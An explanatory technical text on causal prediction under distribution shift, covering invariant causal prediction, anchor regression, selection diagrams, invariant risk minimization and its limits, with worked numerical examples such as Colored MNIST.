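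They also applied the method to United Nations data on fertility rates, with continents as environments and nine possible causes, such as income, education spending and child mortality. Three sets of variables passed the stability test. One contained only the death rate of children under five, and the other two contained the infant death rate along with other variables. The intersection was empty because the two death rates are so closely correlated that either can replace the other.

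An empty intersection can still be informative. Every surviving set contained at least one of the two death rates, so by the same argument as before, at least one of these rates is a direct cause with probability at least 1 − α. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call such a group a defining set. Here, the defining set supports the view that child mortality affects fertility if continents influence fertility only through the nine variables, which is doubtful because of culture and religion.

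To test the predictions, they left out each continent in turn and predicted how fertility in its countries changed between 1973 and 2008. ICP's 80% prediction intervals contained the true change 88% of the time, compared with 61% for those of a random forest, a standard prediction method. ICP did better partly because its intervals are wider, as each one combines the intervals from all surviving sets.

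### The cost of the search

The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion. The search can stop early if the empty set or two sets with no inputs in common pass the test, because the output must then be empty. Otherwise, the user can test only small sets, or first select a few promising inputs with an ordinary regression method. If this selection includes all the true causes with probability at least 1 − α, the guarantee weakens only from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. Meinshausen and colleagues analysed 5,000 genes in 28 minutes on one processor core, not counting the time for this kind of preselection.

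These shortcuts rely on there being few causes or on a good preselection. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no efficient algorithm can work in general unless P = NP, which would make a huge class of apparently hard problems easy. Even with two environments, linear relations and exact knowledge of all the correlations, it is NP-hard to decide whether a stable set with nonzero coefficients exists. The paper proposes a compromise, which is to run an ordinary regression and penalize each input more heavily the more it makes predictions vary between environments. Under extra conditions, a large enough penalty recovers the causal coefficients, and a smaller one gives a mixture of the causal and the ordinary predictor.

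### Getting more than an empty set

Mogensen and colleagues address low power by looking for direct or indirect causes of Y, instead of only direct ones. They take every stable set that has no smaller stable set inside it and output the union of these sets instead of an intersection. With unlimited data, this union contains only direct or indirect causes, and it is itself stable if all variables are observed. In the crop example, it contains both rainfall and soil moisture.

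With finite data, the new method has a weaker guarantee than ICP. If the test wrongly accepts an unstable set, ICP's intersection can only shrink, but the new method's union can gain a false cause. On the yeast data, the new method reported 23 pairs, of which seven were correct, while ICP reported eight, of which six were correct. Requiring stronger evidence that the target gene had changed raised the success rate above 80% but left at most five pairs.

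The method also finds no causes in the three-variable example when only w changes, because the empty set is stable and so the union is empty too. No analysis based only on stability can find the causes of Y from environments in which Y does not change.

### Hidden causes and changes to Y itself

If a hidden variable influences both Y and one of its direct causes, every set may fail the test, leaving the output empty. In other cases, ICP identifies an indirect cause as a direct one. Suppose that in the crop example a hidden soil type affects both moisture and yield, and is equally common in all regions. Moisture alone no longer has a stable relation to yield, because a moist field in a dry region probably has soil that retains water. The sets {rainfall} and {rainfall, moisture} are stable, so ICP outputs rainfall. Peters and colleagues prove that, unless effects cancel exactly, the ideal output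 still contains only direct or indirect causes of Y.

They also describe a version of ICP for hidden variables that the environments do not affect. It requires the distribution of Y − γ·X to be the same in all environments, but allows this difference to depend on X. Ordinary regression can't find γ in that case, so the search is much harder unless one restricts the kinds of intervention.

If an intervention changes the equation for Y, no set is stable, and with enough data the output is empty. With little data, the test may fail to reject a wrong set, and the output could include a variable that isn't a cause. When interventions on Y are rare, Peters and colleagues suggest keeping a set if it is stable in all but a few environments. The user must set the number of allowed exceptions in advance.

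A change in the noise of Y has the same effect, even if the causes act as before. In the earlier example by Arjovsky and colleagues, where the noise variance of both X₁ and Y rose from 10 to 20, ICP would reject {X₁} and every other set. A test could compare only the coefficients and means, but this would discard useful evidence. In the worked example above, when v rose from 1 to 4, only the variance of Y showed that the empty set was unstable. A test that ignored variance would have kept the empty set, so the output would have been empty.

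Heinze-Deml and colleagues point out that comparing only the residuals can also miss changes. Suppose Y is 2X plus noise in one environment and −X plus the same noise in another, and X has the same distribution in both, symmetric around zero. With equal amounts of data from each environment, a line fitted to the pooled data has a slope of 0.5. The residuals are then 1.5X plus noise in the first environment and −1.5X plus noise in the second, which have the same distribution. Checking whether the residuals are correlated with X in each environment would reveal the difference.

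### The need for meaningful variables

ICP can only choose among the variables in the table, so it suits data such as gene activity or national statistics, where each column measures something that could plausibly be a cause. Photographs are unsuitable because their columns would be pixels. Invariant risk minimization aims to learn suitable variables from such raw data while making their relation to the label stable.

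## Methods for limited shifts and partly known causal structure

The worst-case argument for predicting from direct causes allows interventions of any size on any of the inputs. Real changes are often milder. For example, a hospital's new scanner may shift its readings slightly and change nothing else. If we know a limit on the size of the changes, or which mechanisms will change, a predictor can safely use inputs that are not direct causes.

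### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) deals with shifts of limited size. The method needs an anchor, an observed variable A that influences the system but that nothing in the system influences. The anchor can be a measured quantity or a label for the environment, such as a hospital or an experimental batch. Only the training data need to include it.

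The method predicts Y by b·X, with all variables centred at zero. It splits the residual Y − b·X into the part that a linear regression on A explains and the rest, and chooses b to minimize

E[(rest)²] + γ·E[(part explained by A)²]

If A explains part of the residual, the predictor makes systematic errors in some environments, and a larger γ penalizes these errors more heavily. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the usual squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental-variable regression, which uses only the variation in X that comes from A.

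The paper's example has a hidden variable H:

```
A ← +1 or −1 with equal probability
H ← noise
X ← A + H + noise
Y ← X + 2·H + noise
```

All noise terms are independent with variance 1. The causal slope is 1, but ordinary regression gives 1.67 because of H. Instrumental-variable regression instead compares how the averages of X and Y change with A. Both rise by 2 when A goes from −1 to +1, so its estimate is 1. For other values of γ, the slope is 1 + 2/(2 + γ).

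Now suppose that a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift t, so that X ← t + H + noise. The mean squared error of slope b is

t²(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1

| γ | Slope | Error at t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2.24 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| No limit (instrumental variables) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

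Replacing t² with γ in the error formula gives the training objective. Minimizing this objective at γ = 5 therefore minimizes the largest error over all shifts with t² ≤ 5, or up to 2.24 in either direction. The causal slope of 1 has a lower error than the slope for γ = 5 only when the shift exceeds 3.46. This example illustrates Christiansen and colleagues' point that the causal function need not be the best choice when interventions are bounded.

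Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the same equality for linear models in general. For any coefficients, the objective equals the worst-case error over shifts in the directions the anchors moved the variables during training, up to √γ times the typical size of those movements. The guarantee covers only additive shifts in those directions, not changes in the coefficients, such as β in Arjovsky's three-variable example. The user must still choose γ, and cannot learn from the training data how large future shifts will be.

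Unlike instrumental-variable regression, anchor regression keeps its guarantee if the anchor acts directly on Y or on hidden variables. Suppose A acts on the hidden variable, so H ← A + noise and X ← H + noise, while the equation for Y stays the same. If a new environment shifts H by 2, the causal slope has an error of 21, compared with 5.0 for ordinary regression and 4.3 for anchor regression with γ = 5. As γ grows, the slope approaches 3, which is not the causal slope but has an error of 5 however far H shifts.

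Christiansen and colleagues extend part of this approach to curved relations with their method, NILE. It uses an external variable to estimate the causal function inside the training support and assumes that the function continues as a straight line outside it. They prove that the estimate approaches the causal function as the data grow, but the proof depends on the straight-line assumption, which cannot be tested with the training data.

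### Choosing stable inputs from a causal graph

Someone who knows which mechanisms may change can choose stable inputs from a causal graph. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with a simplified model of skin cancer, in which X₁ and X₂ are causes of the disease Y, and X₃ and X₄ are symptoms:

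```
X₁ ← noise + shift
X₂ ← noise + shift
Y  ← X₁ + X₂ + noise
X₃ ← Y + noise + shift
X₄ ← Y + noise
```

The noise terms are independent with variance 1. The shift is 0 in the training population and t in the target population, where the model will be used.

To find the stable sets, one draws a selection diagram, which is the causal graph plus a node with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. A set of inputs is stable if it blocks every path between the added node and Y. Including a variable blocks any path that passes through it, unless both neighbouring arrows on the path point into the variable. In that case, the variable blocks the path only if the set leaves out both it and everything it influences.

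The paths through X₁ and X₂ run forward to Y, so a stable set must include both variables. Arrows point into X₃ from both sides of its path, so the set must leave X₃ out. X₄ is connected to the shift only through the other variables, so including it is optional. Predicting from {X₁, X₂} gives an error of 1 for every t, and predicting from {X₁, X₂, X₄} gives an error of ½. The more accurate stable set therefore includes X₄, which is a symptom of the disease rather than a cause. When there are no hidden common causes, the most accurate stable set contains every input except the direct effects of Y whose mechanisms change and anything downstream of those effects.

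A regression on all four inputs has an error of 1/3 + t²/9. This is lower than the best stable set's error of ½ when t is below 1.22, so the regression is the better choice for small shifts.

In their theory of transportability, Pearl and Elias Bareinboim ask more generally which quantities in a target population researchers can calculate from data collected elsewhere, given a graph and a list of the mechanisms that differ. The simplest case is a stable conditional distribution, which carries over unchanged. Other quantities have to be calculated by combining distributions. In the earlier drug example, the coefficient on the dose was 3 for carriers of a gene and 1 for everyone else. If researchers record the gene in the training data and know that 30% of target patients carry it, they can take a weighted average of the two stable relations and get a coefficient of 1.6, provided that doctors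 choose doses without regard to the gene. Guo and colleagues note that researchers who know the graph can learn each mechanism from a different environment and multiply the results into one joint distribution.

These calculations are reliable only if the graph is correct. In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) point out that Bareinboim and Pearl's theory assumes a known graph and known intervention targets. Medical experts might be able to supply such a graph, but in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) found only 18 papers on building clinical prediction models that carry over to new populations. They list selection diagrams among the available methods and report that developers rarely use such methods, possibly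 because few know about them.

### Searching for stable inputs without a graph

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues search the data for stable inputs. They test subsets much as ICP does, but they keep the passing set that predicts best on held-out training data, whereas ICP intersects all the passing sets. The difference is largest when all the training environments are identical, because every set then passes. ICP outputs the empty set, while their method uses all the inputs.

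The strictness of the test sets the balance between accuracy and stability. If the test never rejects, the method is ordinary regression on the pooled data, and a stricter test excludes more inputs. In simulations with six inputs, three of them causes, the method predicted better in new environments than pooled regression. With more than five training environments, it did about as well as a regression on the true causes.

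The method can exclude an input only if that input's relation to Y changed during training. In a further simulation, it usually kept variables that were affected by Y if nobody had intervened on them. Keeping them is risky because their mechanisms could change later.

Magliacane and colleagues also use unlabelled data from the target environment. Suppose soil moisture determines crop yield and yield determines farm income. The training regions differ only in rainfall, which acts on moisture, and the target region has a new subsidy that changes income. Both {moisture} and {moisture, income} give a stable prediction of yield across the training regions. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' method would choose the second set if it is more accurate, and the subsidy would then make its predictions wrong.

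Statistical tests on the training data can reveal the danger. Rainfall is unrelated to yield among fields with the same moisture, which rules out a hidden common cause of moisture and yield. Rainfall is also unrelated to income among farms with the same yield, which rules out income as a cause of yield. So if the subsidy does not act on yield directly, {moisture} must be stable, whatever else the subsidy affects. Magliacane and colleagues give such test results to an automatic theorem prover, which looks for a set that is stable in every graph consistent with the results. If it finds none, the method makes no prediction. This reasoning also assumes that no effects cancel exactly and that the independences found in training still hold in the target environment.

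They describe the choice of inputs as a trade-off between two biases. Transfer bias comes from using a relation that has changed, and incomplete-information bias comes from leaving out useful inputs. A stable set of inputs has no transfer bias but may have a lot of incomplete-information bias. In 200 simulated systems of three variables, the method gave an answer in 121 cases. Its advantage over ordinary feature selection grew with the size of the shift, but it seemed to do worse than feature selection when the shift was small.

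On real measurements of mice with deleted genes, the method abstained in 170 of 1,000 tasks and did about as well as ordinary selection in the rest. The test was hard because there were only about ten mice per deletion, but it gives no evidence of a practical gain. The method could handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

### Choosing between candidate models with a few target examples

Often the user can't tell which set is stable but can collect a few labelled examples from the target environment. Kostin and colleagues analyse this case for linear regression. The user starts with a list of sets that may be stable, based on partial knowledge of the graph or on tests across the training environments, and fits one candidate model per set to the plentiful training data. They ask how much this list helps compared with fitting a new model to the target examples alone.

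Their procedure has two stages:

1. Fit a regression to half of the target examples, and discard every candidate whose predictions differ from it by more than sampling error could explain. If no candidate is left, use this regression.
2. Use the other half to blend the remaining candidates into one predictor, and discard those that are too far from the blend. Repeat this until nothing more drops out.

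The guarantee concerns excess risk, meaning risk above that of the best linear predictor for the target environment. With d inputs and n target examples, the excess risk is, with high probability, at most

min{ C·d/n, ε + Δ + 3r }

up to a term for the confidence level. The first quantity is what a regression on the target examples alone achieves, so the list can do little harm. In the second, ε is the excess risk of the best candidate, and Δ is the largest gap between the best candidate and any other that the procedure cannot reject. The last term, r, comes from having limited training data and shrinks in proportion to √(d/m) for m training examples.

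The gain can be large when there are many inputs. With 50 inputs, a regression on target examples alone needs on the order of 5,000 examples to reach an excess risk of 0.01. If the list contains a candidate with an excess risk that low and all the others are much worse, the number of target examples needed no longer depends on the desired excess risk, but it must still be somewhat larger than the number of inputs.

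The gain disappears when the candidates are too similar for the target data to separate. The number of target examples needed to tell two candidates apart is proportional to 1 divided by the gap in their risks. Kostin and colleagues prove that with fewer examples, even if the training data are unlimited, every algorithm has in some cases a fixed chance of an excess risk of at least one eighth of the gap.

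In the skin cancer example, the excess risk is t²/9 for the regression on all inputs and 1/6 for the regression on {X₁, X₂, X₄}. At t = 1.2 these are 0.160 and 0.167, so telling the models apart would take on the order of 150 examples, but choosing the wrong one would raise the excess risk by only 0.007. At t = 5 the risks differ by 2.6, and a handful of examples is enough to tell the models apart.

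Keeping a list also avoids a weakness of ICP. Suppose two training environments differ only in a shift of X₁. ICP correctly outputs X₁ as a cause, but a predictor that uses only X₁ has error 2 + t² in the target population, because X₂ shifts there too. All eight sets that contain X₁ pass the stability test, including the best stable set, {X₁, X₂, X₄}. When t is large, a few target examples are enough to eliminate the six unstable sets. Choosing between the two stable sets, which have errors of 1 and ½, does not get easier as the shift grows.

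Kostin and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge is most useful when shifts are large, but their simulations of this example suggest a narrower claim. At large shifts, a list of all 16 subsets, which contains no causal knowledge, did as well as the list derived from the graph, because the target examples were enough to reject the bad models. The lists differed mainly at medium shifts with only four target examples, where the procedure did worse than the best stable model, and worse still with longer lists. With eight examples, the procedure's error came closer to the stable model's for all the lists.

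The researchers also tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with lamps, polarizers and sensors whose causal structure is known. They trained on three environments and tested under an intervention on a different variable. The pooled regression had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and ICP, and the new procedure did well with few target examples. The new procedure had an advantage in this comparison because the other three methods had no target data. The intervention may also lie outside the directions that anchor regression's guarantee covers.

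In a second experiment, on the activity of ten genes in human cells, no subset of the nine input genes passed ICP's stability test, so the researchers used all 512 subsets as candidates. The experiment therefore tests the selection procedure but not the value of causal knowledge.

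## Invariant risk minimization: learning features with a stable relation to the label

Invariant causal prediction selects from the input variables it is given, which in a photograph are the pixels. Arjovsky points out that no fixed set of pixels can have a stable relation to the label, because the object appears in a different place in each picture. The same pixel may show a cow's ear in one photograph and sky in the next. Text has the same problem, since the fifth word of a film review could be almost anything. The shape of an animal or the opinion of a reviewer may well have a stable relation to the label, but a model has to compute these from many pixels or words.

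A function that does this is a representation, written Φ. In a neural network, the early layers compute the features Φ(X), and the last layer, w, turns them into a prediction. Ordinary training adjusts both to reduce the average loss, so Φ will include the colour of the ground if doing so lowers the loss. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, also requires the relation between features and label to be the same in every training environment.

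### The two-level objective

IRM looks for the Φ and w with the lowest total risk, on the condition that w is the best possible final rule for Φ in each environment separately:

```
minimize over Φ and w:   sum over e of Rᵉ(w∘Φ)
subject to:              w minimizes Rᵉ(w'∘Φ) over all rules w',
                         for every training environment e
```

The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for a single Φ already means solving one minimization per environment.

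With the squared loss, or with cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities), the best final rule predicts the mean of Y given the features. The constraint is therefore equivalent to

E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

for every pair of training environments e and e′ and every feature value h that occurs in both. In the cow and camel example, 80% of cows stood on pasture in one environment and 90% in the other, and all camels stood on sand. If Φ reports only the background, then 17% of the sandy pictures show cows in the first environment and 9% in the second, so the background fails the condition. The animal's shape meets it.

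The condition concerns only the mean of Y, so it allows changes in noise that invariant causal prediction does not. IRM therefore accepts X₁ in the earlier three-variable example, where the noise variance v of both X₁ and Y rises from 10 to 20.

Many older methods instead look for features whose own distribution is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show how this can go wrong when label frequencies change. Suppose half the labels are positive in one environment and 90% in another. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier built on them gives positive answers equally often in both. A classifier that does so half the time can be right on at most 60% of the second environment, from 50% true positives and 10% true negatives. (The paper puts this limit at 20%, which is too low.)

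Because the condition applies only to feature values that environments share, it holds trivially if Φ includes something that never takes the same value in two environments, such as a camera's serial number. Arjovsky and colleagues partly avoid this problem by assuming that the final rule is linear, which lets them compare lines fitted to different ranges of feature values.

### From the constraint to a penalty

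Checking the constraint at every step of training takes too much computation, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty D that measures how far w is from optimal in each environment. They minimize total risk plus λ times the total penalty, where λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

Using the squared distance between w and the environment's own best rule as D, though an obvious choice, can lead training away from the representation it should find. Take the three-variable example at v = 10 with features (X₁, c·X₂) and w = (1, 0), so the model predicts X₁. If c is exactly 0, w is optimal and the distance is 0. For any other c, the best rule is (1/11, 10/(11c)), and the squared distance is 0.83 + 0.83/c². This grows without limit as c approaches 0, so reducing it pushes c away from 0, the value that removes X₂ from the representation.

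The trouble arises because solving for the best rule involves dividing by c. The best linear rule satisfies E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], so instead of solving for w, one can measure the squared difference between the two sides. In the example this equals 100c², which falls smoothly to 0 as c goes to 0.

Rescaling can still shrink the penalty without changing the predictions. For example, multiplying the features by 0.01 and w by 100 makes the penalty 10,000 times smaller. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at 1, so that Φ outputs the prediction itself. This doesn't limit the predictions the model can make, because Φ can absorb any rescaling.

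For linear predictors and convex losses, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number per environment is enough to test whether a whole final rule is optimal. A predictor with coefficient vector u can be split into a representation and a rule that is optimal in every environment if and only if u·∇Rᵉ(u) = 0 in every environment e. The quantity u·∇Rᵉ(u) is the rate at which the risk in environment e changes when one scales all the predictions up slightly.

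With the squared loss and w = 1, the difference between the two sides of the equation is half the derivative of the risk with respect to w. Since other losses also have this derivative, Arjovsky and colleagues use its square as the penalty for any loss. The result is the practical version of the method, IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: sum over e of [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

A derivative of 0 means that no stretching or shrinking of the predictions would reduce the risk in that environment. In code, one training step looks like this:

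```
objective = 0
for each training environment e:
    draw two separate batches of examples, A and B, from e
    risk = average loss of the model on A and B
    gA   = derivative of the average loss on A when the
           predictions are multiplied by w, taken at w = 1
    gB   = the same derivative on B
    objective = objective + risk + λ * gA * gB
adjust the model's parameters to reduce the objective
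```

Multiplying the derivatives from two batches gives an estimate of the squared derivative that is correct on average. Squaring the derivative from one batch would overestimate it, because sampling noise would add to the penalty.

### How large the penalty weight must be

The three-variable example is simple enough that the objective can be calculated exactly. For a predictor f and the squared loss, the derivative is 2E[f·(f − Y)].

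If f = X₁, then f − Y is noise unrelated to X₁, so the derivative is 0 in both environments. The risks are 10 and 20, for a total of 30. If f = 0.96·X₂, the derivative is 0.31 at v = 10, where slightly smaller predictions would reduce the risk, and −1.23 at v = 20, where slightly larger ones would. The squared derivatives sum to about 1.60 and the risks to only 1.94. The objective is 1.94 + 1.60λ for f = 0.96·X₂ and 30 for the causal predictor, f = X₁, so the causal predictor scores worse whenever λ is below about 17.5.

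| Predictor | Total risk | Total penalty | Objective at λ = 10 | Objective at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| X₁ | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.96·X₂ | 1.94 | 1.60 | 18.0 | 1,606 |
| 0.0625·X₁ + 0.9375·X₂ (ERM) | 1.88 | 0.69 | 8.7 | 689 |
| 0.918·X₁ + 0.235·X₂ | 18.4 | 0.0024 | 18.4 | 20.8 |

The ERM predictor has a lower objective than the causal predictor until λ reaches about 41. Even at λ = 1,000, the causal predictor has a higher objective than the mixture in the last row, which minimizes the objective at that weight.

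The causal predictor does not minimize the objective at any finite λ. Only X₁ and the constant 0 have exactly zero penalty in both environments. But adding a small weight b on X₂, and adjusting the weight on X₁ to match, reduces the total risk by about 60b while the penalty rises only in proportion to b⁴, so a small enough b always lowers the objective. The best weight on X₂ is 0.235 at λ = 1,000, 0.115 at λ = 10,000 and 0.026 at λ = 1,000,000. If X₂ is then set to 100 at v = 10, the predictors for λ = 1,000 and λ = 1,000,000 have errors of about 562 and 17, compared with 10 for X₁ alone.

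The user therefore needs a large λ, but ordinary validation would select λ = 0, because the ERM predictor has the lowest error on held-out data from the training environments. Holding out a whole environment doesn't help if it differs only in v, because X₂ is still an excellent predictor there. Validation can lead to a large λ only if the held-out environment breaks the link between Y and X₂, or if the user judges the predictors by something other than error.

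In their sample code for a version of this model, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the error by 0.00001, which is equivalent to setting λ = 100,000. Such a large weight can make training unstable. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent programmer's attempt to reproduce the method, reports that the original code starts with no penalty and then jumps to a high one. A plausible reason is that always predicting 0 also gives zero penalty, so a model trained under a heavy penalty from the start could settle near that solution. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the result depends on the starting point even for linear predictors, because the objective is not convex.

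### The linear theorem

Arjovsky shows that if a representation is invariant across all environments, including unseen ones, good training performance carries over to new environments. Suppose the distribution of Y given the features differs by at most δ between environments, the loss never exceeds C, and the average training loss is at most η at every feature value. Then the risk in any environment is at most η + Cδ. For example, if the training error rate is at most 5% at every feature value and δ = 0.02, the error rate in a new environment is at most 7%.

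The harder question is when invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues answer it for a linear model:

```
Y = γ·Z₁ + ε       (ε has mean 0 and is independent of Z₁)
X = S(Z₁, Z₂)
```

Z₁ is the stable features, such as the causes of Y, and Z₂ is other features, such as the effects of Y, whose relation to Z₁ and ε may change between environments. The learner does not observe Z₁ or Z₂ directly. Its inputs X are a fixed linear mixture S of both, and some linear function must be able to recover Z₁ from X. Each column of the data might therefore be a weighted sum of causes and effects, in which case searching for a stable subset of columns would be useless.

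Let X have d columns, and let Φ be linear with rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of them. The theorem says that if Φ yields an invariant predictor across the training environments, and these lie in "general position", then the predictor is invariant across all environments. General position has two requirements:

- There are more than d − r + d/r training environments.
- For every nonzero vector x, the vectors E[XᵉXᵉᵀ]x − E[Xᵉεᵉ], one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

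Let x be the difference between the predictor's coefficients and those of the stable rule. Because the predictor is optimal in every training environment, Φ must map each environment's vector to zero. Φ has rank r, so the vectors it maps to zero span at most d − r dimensions. If x were nonzero, the environments' vectors would span more than that under the general position assumption, so x must be zero.

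Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, with enough environments, the second requirement holds with probability 1 if the covariance matrices are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Real environments are not drawn this way, so the result doesn't guarantee that they are varied enough.

The number of environments the theorem requires is a more practical obstacle. Representations that discard less information need fewer environments. With ten columns, the theorem requires 20 environments for a representation of rank 1, 14 for rank 2 and 8 for rank 5. With 784 columns, the number of pixels in a small 28-by-28 image, it requires 1,568 for a representation of rank 1.

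These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. By the theorem, four environments suffice in the three-variable example, but two were enough to rule out every predictor except X₁ and 0. Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on simulated data with ten causes and ten effects in only three environments. They used eight variants of the data, including some where a hidden variable influenced the data or the inputs were mixtures of causes and effects. IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than both ERM and invariant causal prediction in every variant. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs, including true causes, partly because a small violation of the assumptions can make a statistical test reject every set of inputs. The same violation changes IRM's solution only slightly.

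### The missing nonlinear guarantee

IRMv1 can train any neural network, but the theorem covers only linear representations with linear final rules, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each new environment also removes some of the possible solutions in the nonlinear case, but they could not find a nonlinear version of general position that they could prove holds almost always.

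Arjovsky's thesis, finished later the same year, contains a nonlinear theorem, but it simply assumes a version of general position. The theorem requires more than q/p environments for a representation with q adjustable parameters and p features, so a network with a million parameters and 100 features would need more than 10,000 environments. He describes the result as "mostly illustrative" and says it can't be applied directly to real data.

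Invariant risk minimization can also fail when the model is too simple to represent a stable relation. Suppose Y = X², where X is normally distributed around 0 with a variance that depends on the environment. The only invariant linear predictor is the constant 0, although X is the sole cause of Y and their relation is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest reducing λ in such cases to rely more on ordinary training.

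### Colored MNIST

To test IRM on a nonlinear problem, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each image as follows:

1. Assign the label 0 to the digits 0 to 4 and the label 1 to the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label with probability 25%.
3. Choose a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap it with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 20% and 10% in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment.

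Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. A classifier that recognised every digit and ignored colour would predict the label correctly 75% of the time in all three sets. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
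| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on colour and did much worse than chance at test. Its training accuracy was above the 85% expected from the best rule on the pooled training environments, so it had probably also memorized some of the randomly flipped labels. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher at test. IRM still used colour to some extent, since its accuracy fell by four points between training and test, and its test accuracy was six points below the grayscale model's.

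The problem was solvable mainly because the design made colour's reliability differ between the training environments. If colour had agreed with the label 80% of the time in both, it would have been just as stable as shape, and IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it.

Even as designed, the difference is subtle. In both training environments, the most accurate yes-or-no rule based on colour is to answer 1 for red and 0 for green. Only the correct confidence differs, and IRM can detect this because a model minimizes cross-entropy only if its probabilities are right. A model that uses colour alone and is always 85% confident has a total cross-entropy of 0.85 and a total penalty of 0.015. A model that uses shape alone has a total cross-entropy of 1.12 and no penalty, so it has the lower objective only if λ is above about 19.

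ERM fails so badly because the 25% label noise makes colour a better predictor than shape in training, and more data of the same kind would not help. Without the noise, shape would predict the label perfectly, and ERM could learn the right rule from enough data, as in the cow example.

The test also has only one environment-dependent feature, and the relation between shape and label is exactly stable by construction. Arjovsky proves that two environments are enough for problems of this type. In these problems, a stable but noisy rule produces a binary label from a hidden cause, the label produces a binary effect, and the input reveals both cause and effect. For almost any two values of the effect's reliability, every representation that is invariant across the two environments ignores the effect. The proof uses the full condition on the mean of Y given the features, which is stricter than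 the IRMv1 penalty.

Digits and labels also occur at the same rates in all three environments, so a method that matches the distribution of the features given the label could in principle solve the task equally well, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore shows that IRM can remove a misleading feature from images when its assumptions hold, but gives little evidence that IRM is better than other methods that use environments.

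IRM has proved harder to apply to larger networks. In *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lin (2022) shows that IRM turns into ERM when a network overfits. Once a network predicts every training label correctly with near certainty, its risk is close to 0 in every environment. Rescaling the predictions can then hardly reduce the risk, so the penalty nearly vanishes whichever features the network uses. In Lin's experiments, slightly enlarging the network or reducing the training data made IRM methods much worse. On the original paper's web page, last updated in 2022, Arjovsky and colleagues call making the idea work at scale "a thorny problem" but say it is too early to give up.

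## Why stability across training environments may not extend to new ones

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, stability across enough training environments implies stability everywhere. Their theorem doesn't cover fewer environments or nonlinear models. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyze both cases for one class of classification problems. With too few environments, the best solution to IRM's objective relies on environment-dependent features. In the nonlinear case, a predictor can look almost perfectly invariant across the training environments and still fail in new ones.

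### A model with stable and environment-dependent features

Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that each environment e generates its data as follows:

```
Y  ← +1 or −1, with the same probabilities everywhere
Z₁ ← a·Y + noise                        (stable features)
Z₂ ← mᵉ·Y + noise with variance vᵉ      (environment-dependent features)
X  ← f(Z₁, Z₂)
```

Z₁ and Z₂ are lists of features, and all the noise is normal and independent. The vector a and the distribution of the noise in Z₁ are the same in every environment, but mᵉ and vᵉ can change. The learner sees X, Y and the environment, with unlimited data from each training environment. f can be any function that loses no information, so in principle someone could recover both sets of features from X.

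The goal is to find the best classifier that uses only Z₁. Its risk is the same in every environment, but any classifier that uses Z₂ can fail badly if mᵉ changes sign.

### Too few environments in the linear case

Let k be the number of environment-dependent features and E the number of training environments. For linear f and linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove two results:

- If E is greater than k, then every representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and has a nonzero final rule ignores Z₂, barring exact coincidences among the environments.
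- If E is at most k and the vectors mᵉ are linearly independent, some representation uses Z₂, satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower risk in training than the best classifier on Z₁. IRM's best solution therefore uses Z₂.

A small example shows how the constraint fails. Suppose the data have one stable feature, with mean +1 or −1 depending on the label, and two environment-dependent features. Both labels are equally common, and all noise has variance 1. The value of mᵉ is (2, 1) in the first training environment and (1, 2) in the second.

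If a feature has mean +m or −m and variance v, the log-odds of the label equal 2m/v times the feature. The first environment-dependent feature therefore has a coefficient of 4 in one environment and 2 in the other, and the second feature's coefficient also changes. But their sum has mean +3 or −3 and variance 2 in both environments, so its coefficient is 3 in both and IRM cannot rule it out. The table gives the accuracy of three predictors, including in a new environment that reverses the relation.

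| Features used | mᵉ = (2, 1) | mᵉ = (1, 2) | mᵉ = (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the other two | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Stable feature and sum | 99% | 99% | 7% |

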